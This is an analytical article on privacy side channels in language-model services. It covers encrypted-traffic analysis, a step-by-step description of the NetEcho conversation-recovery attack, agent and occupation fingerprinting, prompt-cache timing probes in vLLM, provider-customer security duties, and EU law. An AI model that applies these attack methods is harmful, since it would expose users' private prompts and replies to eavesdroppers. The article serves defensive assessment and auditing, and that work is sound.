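Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested, where groups of five tokens removed most of the risk. But it doesn't always work, since Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens per packet and were still among the 17 with a projected precision of 100 per cent. On Grok 3 mini, dummy packets reduced the score of a size-only classifier from 90.0 to 72.1 per cent, but they made no difference on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

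A score of 92.9 per cent after padding may be too low for finding rare conversations. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4 per cent against GPT-4o mini on Azure without this padding, but its projected precision was only 2.3 per cent at a setting that caught a tenth of the target conversations. This supports Microsoft's view that its padding leaves no practical risk, although McDonald and Bar Or did not publish a false-positive rate for padded traffic. They add that better attacks could change the assessment.

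Padding also leaves the timing of the reply unchanged. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that padding reduced the accuracy of their NetEcho attack to what an eavesdropper could achieve from the number of tokens per group alone. An eavesdropper can learn almost nothing from that number for GPT-4o, but a good deal for DeepSeek.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before any provider had deployed a fix. By November, four companies had done so:

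- OpenAI, in August, added a field named "obfuscation" that contains random text of varying length.
- xAI also addressed the problem in August.
- Mistral added a similar field, named "p", in September.
- Microsoft adopted OpenAI's method for the models on Azure in October.

Other providers, which the paper doesn't name, declined to make changes or did not respond. OpenAI had already padded its chatbot's traffic but, according to Zhang and colleagues, had left its API unpadded.

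McDonald and Bar Or advise users to avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a virtual private network (VPN), or turn off streaming where the service allows it.

### Attempts to recover whole conversations

A provider's padding protects only the connection between the provider and whoever receives the reply. If another company builds a website on the provider's API, its server removes the padding and sends the text on to the user in new packets. Zhang and colleagues tested such a site, built on GPT-4o with Next.js, a common web framework. They identified which of ten medical topics a conversation was about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent on the API itself, because the site sent every token separately. Only one of the seven common arrangements they surveyed was fully protected, the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves, which both batch and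 pad their replies.

NetEcho goes beyond topics and tries to recover both the prompt and the reply:

1. The attacker sends thousands of similar prompts to the same application and stores each conversation with its traffic.
2. A program finds the stored conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's.
3. A language model on the attacker's own computer writes a reply in the style of those conversations, using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
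4. A second model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, keeps those whose traffic matches best, and repeats the process up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95 per cent, but they count an attempt as a success if the recovered text is more than 50 per cent similar to the original, averaged over the prompt and the reply. This success rate is not very informative for the medical conversations. Their prompts were patient descriptions in a fixed format, so the stored prompts from step 2 already had a similarity in meaning of 0.943 to the victim's. The rest of the attack left the similarity between 0.937 and 0.962, and slightly lowered it on three of the six services tested.

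The replies about legal clauses are better evidence. On DeepSeek's website, the attack raised the character-by-character similarity from 0.42 for the stored replies to 0.90. On the GPT-4o API, where the eavesdropper saw only the combined length of each group of tokens, the similarity reached 0.49. The legal prompts were harder to recover because the eavesdropper has to infer them from the reply. Their similarity was about 0.45 on every service.

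The attack was cheap. Recovering 1,200 conversations took about 150 hours of graphics-processor time and about $55 in calls to commercial models, including those for the stored examples. In a larger test with 100 legal topics, the eavesdropper spent $1,000 on examples and still identified the topic 92 per cent of the time on the website and 80 per cent on the API. But *SkillWatermark* points out that the method relies on the structured vocabulary of fields such as medicine and law. The attacker must also know which application the victim uses and have collected conversations of the same kind, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on ordinary chats about unpredictable subjects.

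### Recognising agents and their users

An agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out, produces more varied traffic than a chatbot. When an agent creates an image, for example, the eavesdropper sees a short stream of text, a pause and then a large download. A web search produces one burst of traffic while the agent retrieves pages and another while it summarises them.

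*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called AgentPrint that uses these patterns. It divides the traffic into short periods and counts the packets and bytes in each. A classifier trained on these counts recognised, with 94.1 per cent accuracy, which of five kinds of activity an agent was performing. It also identified which of 50 agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents that the classifier had not seen before.

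The choice of agents can reveal something about the user, since a doctor is more likely than a software engineer to use an agent for diagnosing diseases. The researchers sorted occupations into 12 groups and had the program name the three most likely groups for each user. The right group was among the three for 73.9 per cent of 3,306 simulated users in occupations with more use for language models. When the researchers included all 923 occupations in their database, the figure fell to 58.9 per cent. Three groups picked at random would include the right one 25 per cent of the time.

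The figure was 69.1 per cent in a study of 49 real people, based on which agents they preferred to use. That is a good result for the attacker, but the sample is small, and a list of three groups out of 12 describes someone's job only roughly.

### Identifying the model and the kind of request

For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges to test what else encrypted traffic reveals. Their summary reports 97.7 per cent accuracy in identifying which of ten models produced a reply, and 76.7 per cent in identifying which of six categories a prompt belonged to. The detailed results are lower, at 95.7 per cent for the model and, when the classifier used only the replies, 67.4 per cent for the category. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time for the model and 16.7 per cent for the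 category.

The paper's title refers to cloud services, but the researchers downloaded all ten models and ran them on their own server. A commercial provider may group and pad tokens differently, and its other customers' requests would affect the timing. The researchers produced the 60,000 exchanges by sending only 60 prompts, ten per category, to each model 100 times. They tested the classifier on prompts it had not seen, but having so few prompts makes it hard to know how well it would recognise the many ways people ask for the same kind of help.

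Most of the information about the model came from bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets travelling in the same direction. Burst measurements alone identified the model with 94.2 per cent accuracy. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for each model but took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the server may have sent extra data of a fixed size that differed between models. If so, the classifier may have relied partly on a detail of their server software that other servers might not share.

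The timing and sizes of the reply packets mattered most for identifying the prompt category. The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics, probably because both lead to long answers in several steps. The request packets alone identified the category 51.7 per cent of the time. Requests for a summary, for example, are much longer than the others because they include the text to be summarised.

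Changes to the prompt or the model's settings made the model harder to recognise. Adding instructions before and after the user's text reduced accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent in one test, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0 and 88.8 per cent. With 20 candidate models instead of 10, the classifier was still right 92.2 per cent of the time.

In all these tests, the right answer was on a fixed list, and the eavesdropper had already recorded examples of everything on it. If a user talked to a model that wasn't on the list, the classifier would still name one that was. Pouryousef and colleagues withheld the packets' destination address from the classifier, but on a public network an eavesdropper can often use that address to tell which company runs the service. Knowing the company leaves far fewer models to choose from, but the eavesdropper still needs recent recordings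 of each one.

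## How security duties are divided between provider and customer

Cloud companies publish shared responsibility models that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, network and the software that divides a machine between customers. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers the programs they run there and the data they store.

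The customer's share of security duties depends on what they rent. Someone who rents a virtual machine from AWS has to install the operating system's security updates, configure the firewall and maintain every program on the machine. With the storage service S3, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and customers only decide what to store, who can read it and how to encrypt it. Google Cloud describes a similar shift of duties to the provider as customers move from infrastructure to platforms to finished software, but says the provider is always responsible for the network and infrastructure, and the customer for data and access policies.

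Applied to a language model, the division looks roughly like this:

| Task | Rented machine | Managed platform | Finished API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating virtual machines on shared hardware | Cloud company | Cloud company | Provider or its cloud company |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | Cloud company | Provider |
| Configuring the prompt cache | Customer | Both | Provider |
| Keeping the application's users apart | Customer | Customer | Customer |
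| Deciding what data to send | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Under this model, the cloud company is responsible for preventing attacks between virtual machines on a shared processor. But it depends on the chip maker, which the model leaves out. When researchers reported a leak between partitions of a GPU, Nvidia replied that customers who don't trust each other don't share the connection involved. That leaves the cloud company to keep those customers apart.

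### What the AI versions cover

Microsoft divides an AI system into a platform that runs the model, an application that builds prompts and shows the replies, and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it, although a provider may offer some controls as settings. By that rule, the provider of a finished API has to secure its prompt cache, but the customer may have to use a setting such as a cache key. Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products such as its Copilot assistants, which leave them the least to secure.

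AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts projects into five scopes, from an employee using a public chatbot to a company training its own model. Scope 3 covers applications built on another company's API, and there AWS concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. AWS also warns that models have no access controls for data in a prompt, so the application should check a user's rights before adding a document. That check doesn't prevent cache probing, because the attacker already has the document and wants to know whether someone else sent it.

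Google Cloud lists its duties for its AI platform as protecting the infrastructure, securing the platform and complying with data protection law. Customers have to manage access, keep their software up to date, secure their applications and watch them for security incidents.

None of these three pages mentions side channels or shared prompt caches. Google's more detailed guidance, *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025), lists what Google does and what the customer should consider for each of Google's AI security controls, including encryption, access rights and tests with hostile prompts. It advises customers to monitor an agent's response times for slowdowns that an attack might cause, but it doesn't discuss cache sharing or say that response times could leak information.

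In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a more general scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*. It requires exactly one accountable party for each activity. It makes whoever serves a model responsible for running it in isolated or confidential computing environments, which comes close to a duty to separate caches. CoSAI also notes that AWS has not published a shared responsibility model for AI. The scoping matrix helps customers classify their projects but doesn't assign each task to AWS or the customer.

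General privacy promises don't rule out shared caches either. Microsoft states that its Azure AI Agent Service does not share prompts and completions across customers. A provider could keep that promise and still let customers share a KV cache, because a cache hit only confirms one customer's guess about another's text and never delivers the text itself.

### A patch that the operator has to switch on

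vLLM shows how the work of closing a leak can pass to whoever runs the software. A group of outside researchers wrote to the maintainers that cache hits shortened the time to first token enough for an attacker to notice. vLLM published their letter as security advisory GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r, and the flaw received the public identifier CVE-2025-46570.

The researchers tested vLLM 0.5.1 on one A100 processor with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They set the cache's block size to two tokens instead of the usual 16. With eight matching tokens, response times separated hits from misses almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). With one matching token, the AUC was 0.571, barely better than chance. At the usual block size, eight matching tokens would not produce a hit, so the test is weak evidence of how much an attacker could learn from a normal installation.

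MITRE's *CVE-2025-46570*, the official record, rates the severity as 2.6 out of 10, which counts as low. The score comes from a public formula, version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System:

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.18
score = 1.41 + 1.18 = 2.59, rounded up to 2.6

The 0.22 represents a low loss of confidentiality. The four factors after 8.22 represent an attack that works over a network (0.85), is complex (0.44), requires an ordinary account (0.62) and requires the victim to take some action (0.62).

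The score depends most on how serious the loss of confidentiality is. Rating the loss as high, which has a value of 0.56 in the formula, would raise the score to 4.8, or medium. The victim's only action is to send a prompt, which is normal use of the service. Not counting that as a required action would raise the score further, to 5.3. A low rating is reasonable if the attacker can only confirm that someone uses a known template, but it seems too low for a server that handles medical records.

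In April 2025 a contributor, dr75 (2025), submitted the change that became the fix, which adds an optional cache-salt field to each request. Requests without a salt still share cache entries with one another. According to NIST's vulnerability entry, *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025), version 0.9.0 patched the issue.

Operators who install vLLM 0.9.0 still have to set a salt to close the leak, and vLLM's 2026 documentation still describes salts as optional. In April 2026, obormot identified a system prompt with a single probe on a server that was running version 0.19.1 with no salt set, and a company that checks only version numbers would have recorded that server as patched.

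The operator has to assign the salts, so it must know which customer sent each request. vLLM's built-in password check is not enough for this. The vLLM security guide warns that the check covers only some of the server's addresses and that operators should not rely on it alone.

Leaving salts off by default is defensible because the software has no information about who an operator's customers are, and an operator that serves a single team would lose cache hits without gaining any privacy. A commercial API is different because the provider bills each account and so knows which requests come from different customers.

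### Who can close each leak

The party that can close a leak is often not the one it harms.

| Leak | Who can observe it | Who can close it | Who bears the harm | What a customer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size or design from response times | Any customer of the API | Provider | Provider | Nothing, but the customer's data is not at risk |
| Traces on shared hardware | Someone running a program on the same machine | Cloud company, chip maker | Whoever runs the model, and its users | Rent a whole machine |
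| Shared prompt cache | Anyone whose requests use the same cache | Provider between accounts, application developer between users | The sender and anyone the text describes | Send an isolation key for each user, or turn caching off |
| Pooled relay accounts | The relay's other customers | Relay, if the provider offers enough caches or accepts a label | The relay's customers | Use their own provider account |
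| Size and timing of network traffic | Internet provider, or anyone on the same wireless network | Whoever sends the reply to the user | The user | Turn off streaming, or use a VPN |

The measures in the last column give only partial protection. Even with streaming turned off, an eavesdropper can see how long the whole reply took and roughly how much data it contained. A VPN hides the traffic from the local network but exposes its pattern to the VPN company.

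On a vLLM server that accepts salts, a customer can protect their own text by choosing a long random salt, even if nobody else uses one. But if a gateway drops the salt, the customer loses that protection and may get no warning.

Customers have no reason to complain about the architecture leak, and the provider can decide whether it is worth closing. With a shared cache, the provider or relay gets the savings while its customers bear the risk. obormot thinks this is why many operators have not separated their caches. He compares this to the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, and says some fixes for them made programs 10 to 30 per cent slower.

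### What European law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a prompt contains personal data. Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". It binds both the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and any processor that handles it on the controller's behalf. Both must consider the state of the art, the cost and the possible harm to people. Suggested measures include encryption, keeping systems confidential over time, and regular testing.

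Suppose a clinic sends patients' questions through a relay to a model provider. The clinic is normally the controller, the relay is its processor, and the provider is a further processor engaged by the relay. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the relay needs the clinic's authorisation to use the provider and has to impose the same data protection duties on it by contract. If the provider fails to meet them, the relay remains fully liable to the clinic.

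Article 32 doesn't mention side channels or require separate caches. The state of the art counts against an operator that still shares cached private text between customers, because cache salts have been available since 2025 and the large providers keep their customers' caches separate. Cost counts in the operator's favour, since separate caches made users wait 2 to 118 per cent longer in published tests. For patients' questions, the possible harm is serious enough that a regulator would probably expect separation. Encryption alone may not be enough either, because researchers have shown how to recognise a medical topic from encrypted traffic.

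Violating Article 32 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Processors must report a personal data breach to the controller without undue delay. The controller normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the authorities, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. A cache attack could easily go unreported because each probe looks like an ordinary request.

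The GDPR doesn't protect a company's confidential system prompt if it contains no personal data. The company then has to rely on its contract or on trade secret law.

The EU's AI Act mentions this kind of attack more directly, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks", a term the Act doesn't define. The Act's introductory text also mentions attacks on the computing infrastructure beneath an AI system, so the term could reasonably cover a cache probe.

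The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, which may be the company that built the recruitment software rather than the one that runs the language model. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. Free and open-source tools such as vLLM are exempt from this requirement.

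Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The later dates apply only if the amendment has become law, which companies can check in the current consolidated text.

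Separate rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty mainly protects the model itself, for example from theft, and doesn't clearly cover one customer learning what another has sent.

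### What each side cannot see

Customers can argue that security should be entirely the provider's responsibility, because only the provider can inspect or change the serving system. Customers can find a leak from the outside, but they can't prove that there is none. obormot suggests that customers test their own provider with two accounts. One account keeps sending a long private prompt, and the other sends that prompt and several decoys of the same length, once each. A clearly faster reply to the private prompt reveals a shared cache. If all the prompts take equally long, the caches may be separate, or the two accounts' requests may have reached different servers.

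Providers can reply that they don't know who a customer's users are. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider can separate caches only by the identities it receives, and that a relay may pass on only its own identity. The provider could treat every request as a different person's, but then nobody would benefit from caching.

Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different boundaries. The provider can tell accounts apart, so it can separate them without being asked. Only the application's developer or the relay knows which users within an account should be kept apart. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says that businesses between the model provider and the end users must follow the provider's terms and also protect their own customers' data.

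CoSAI's rule that each activity has one accountable party works here only if the task is split in two. The relay is accountable for attaching the right label to every request, and the provider is accountable for keeping requests with different labels separate.

Leaving the remaining settings to customers is also risky. Google Cloud acknowledges that the shared responsibility model requires customers to understand every service and its configuration options in detail, and that most cloud security breaches result from misconfiguration. It offers recommended default settings and calls this approach "shared fate". A similar approach to prompt caches would keep each user's cache separate until the customer declares that users may share.

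### What contracts and audits would have to disclose

CoSAI says customers should request evidence from a cloud or platform provider, such as a SOC 2 Type II report and a summary of penetration tests. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent auditor assesses whether a company's stated security controls worked over a period of time. The report will probably not cover cache separation unless the company listed it among those controls. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, will also miss a leak through a shared cache unless the testers use one account to probe for another's text.

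To judge the risks, a customer would need to know:

- which requests can share a cache, for each model and each route, including backup routes
- how long cached text lasts, and whether the customer can delete it or turn caching off
- whether other customers can run programs on the same hardware
- whether the provider pads and groups streamed tokens, and whether that protection extends to the user's own connection
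- for a relay, whose provider account it uses and whether a label for each customer accompanies every request, including retries

The contract also has to define terms such as "stored prompt". Curry and Beanish report that Google Cloud commits not to store prompts for longer than reasonably necessary to produce the output. Google's automatic caching can keep entries for up to 24 hours, so customers need to know whether the cached keys and values count as a stored prompt.

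A provider can change how its service works, so the contract should list the protections the customer relies on and require the provider to give notice before changing them. It should also let the customer test for leaks between its own accounts. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to the law and contracts, so the contract has to specify who pays when one occurs.

An auditor with access to the system can check how the server computes its cache keys, which is more reliable than measuring response times. The auditor can also check whether the logs record which account created each cache entry and which accounts later used it. Without these records, a provider could not tell a customer after an incident whether anyone else had used the customer's cached text.

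Outside tests are still useful for checking whether the live service matches its description, but they must include enough requests to detect a rare leak. In the 2025 audit of OpenRouter, only 4.8 per cent of the requests to OpenAI through the relay's account revealed the leak. If each request independently has a 4.8 per cent chance of revealing it, an auditor who sends ten requests has a 61 per cent chance of missing it (0.952¹⁰), and needs to send 61 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Auditors who find no leak should therefore report how many requests they made on each route and how rare a leak they could have detected.
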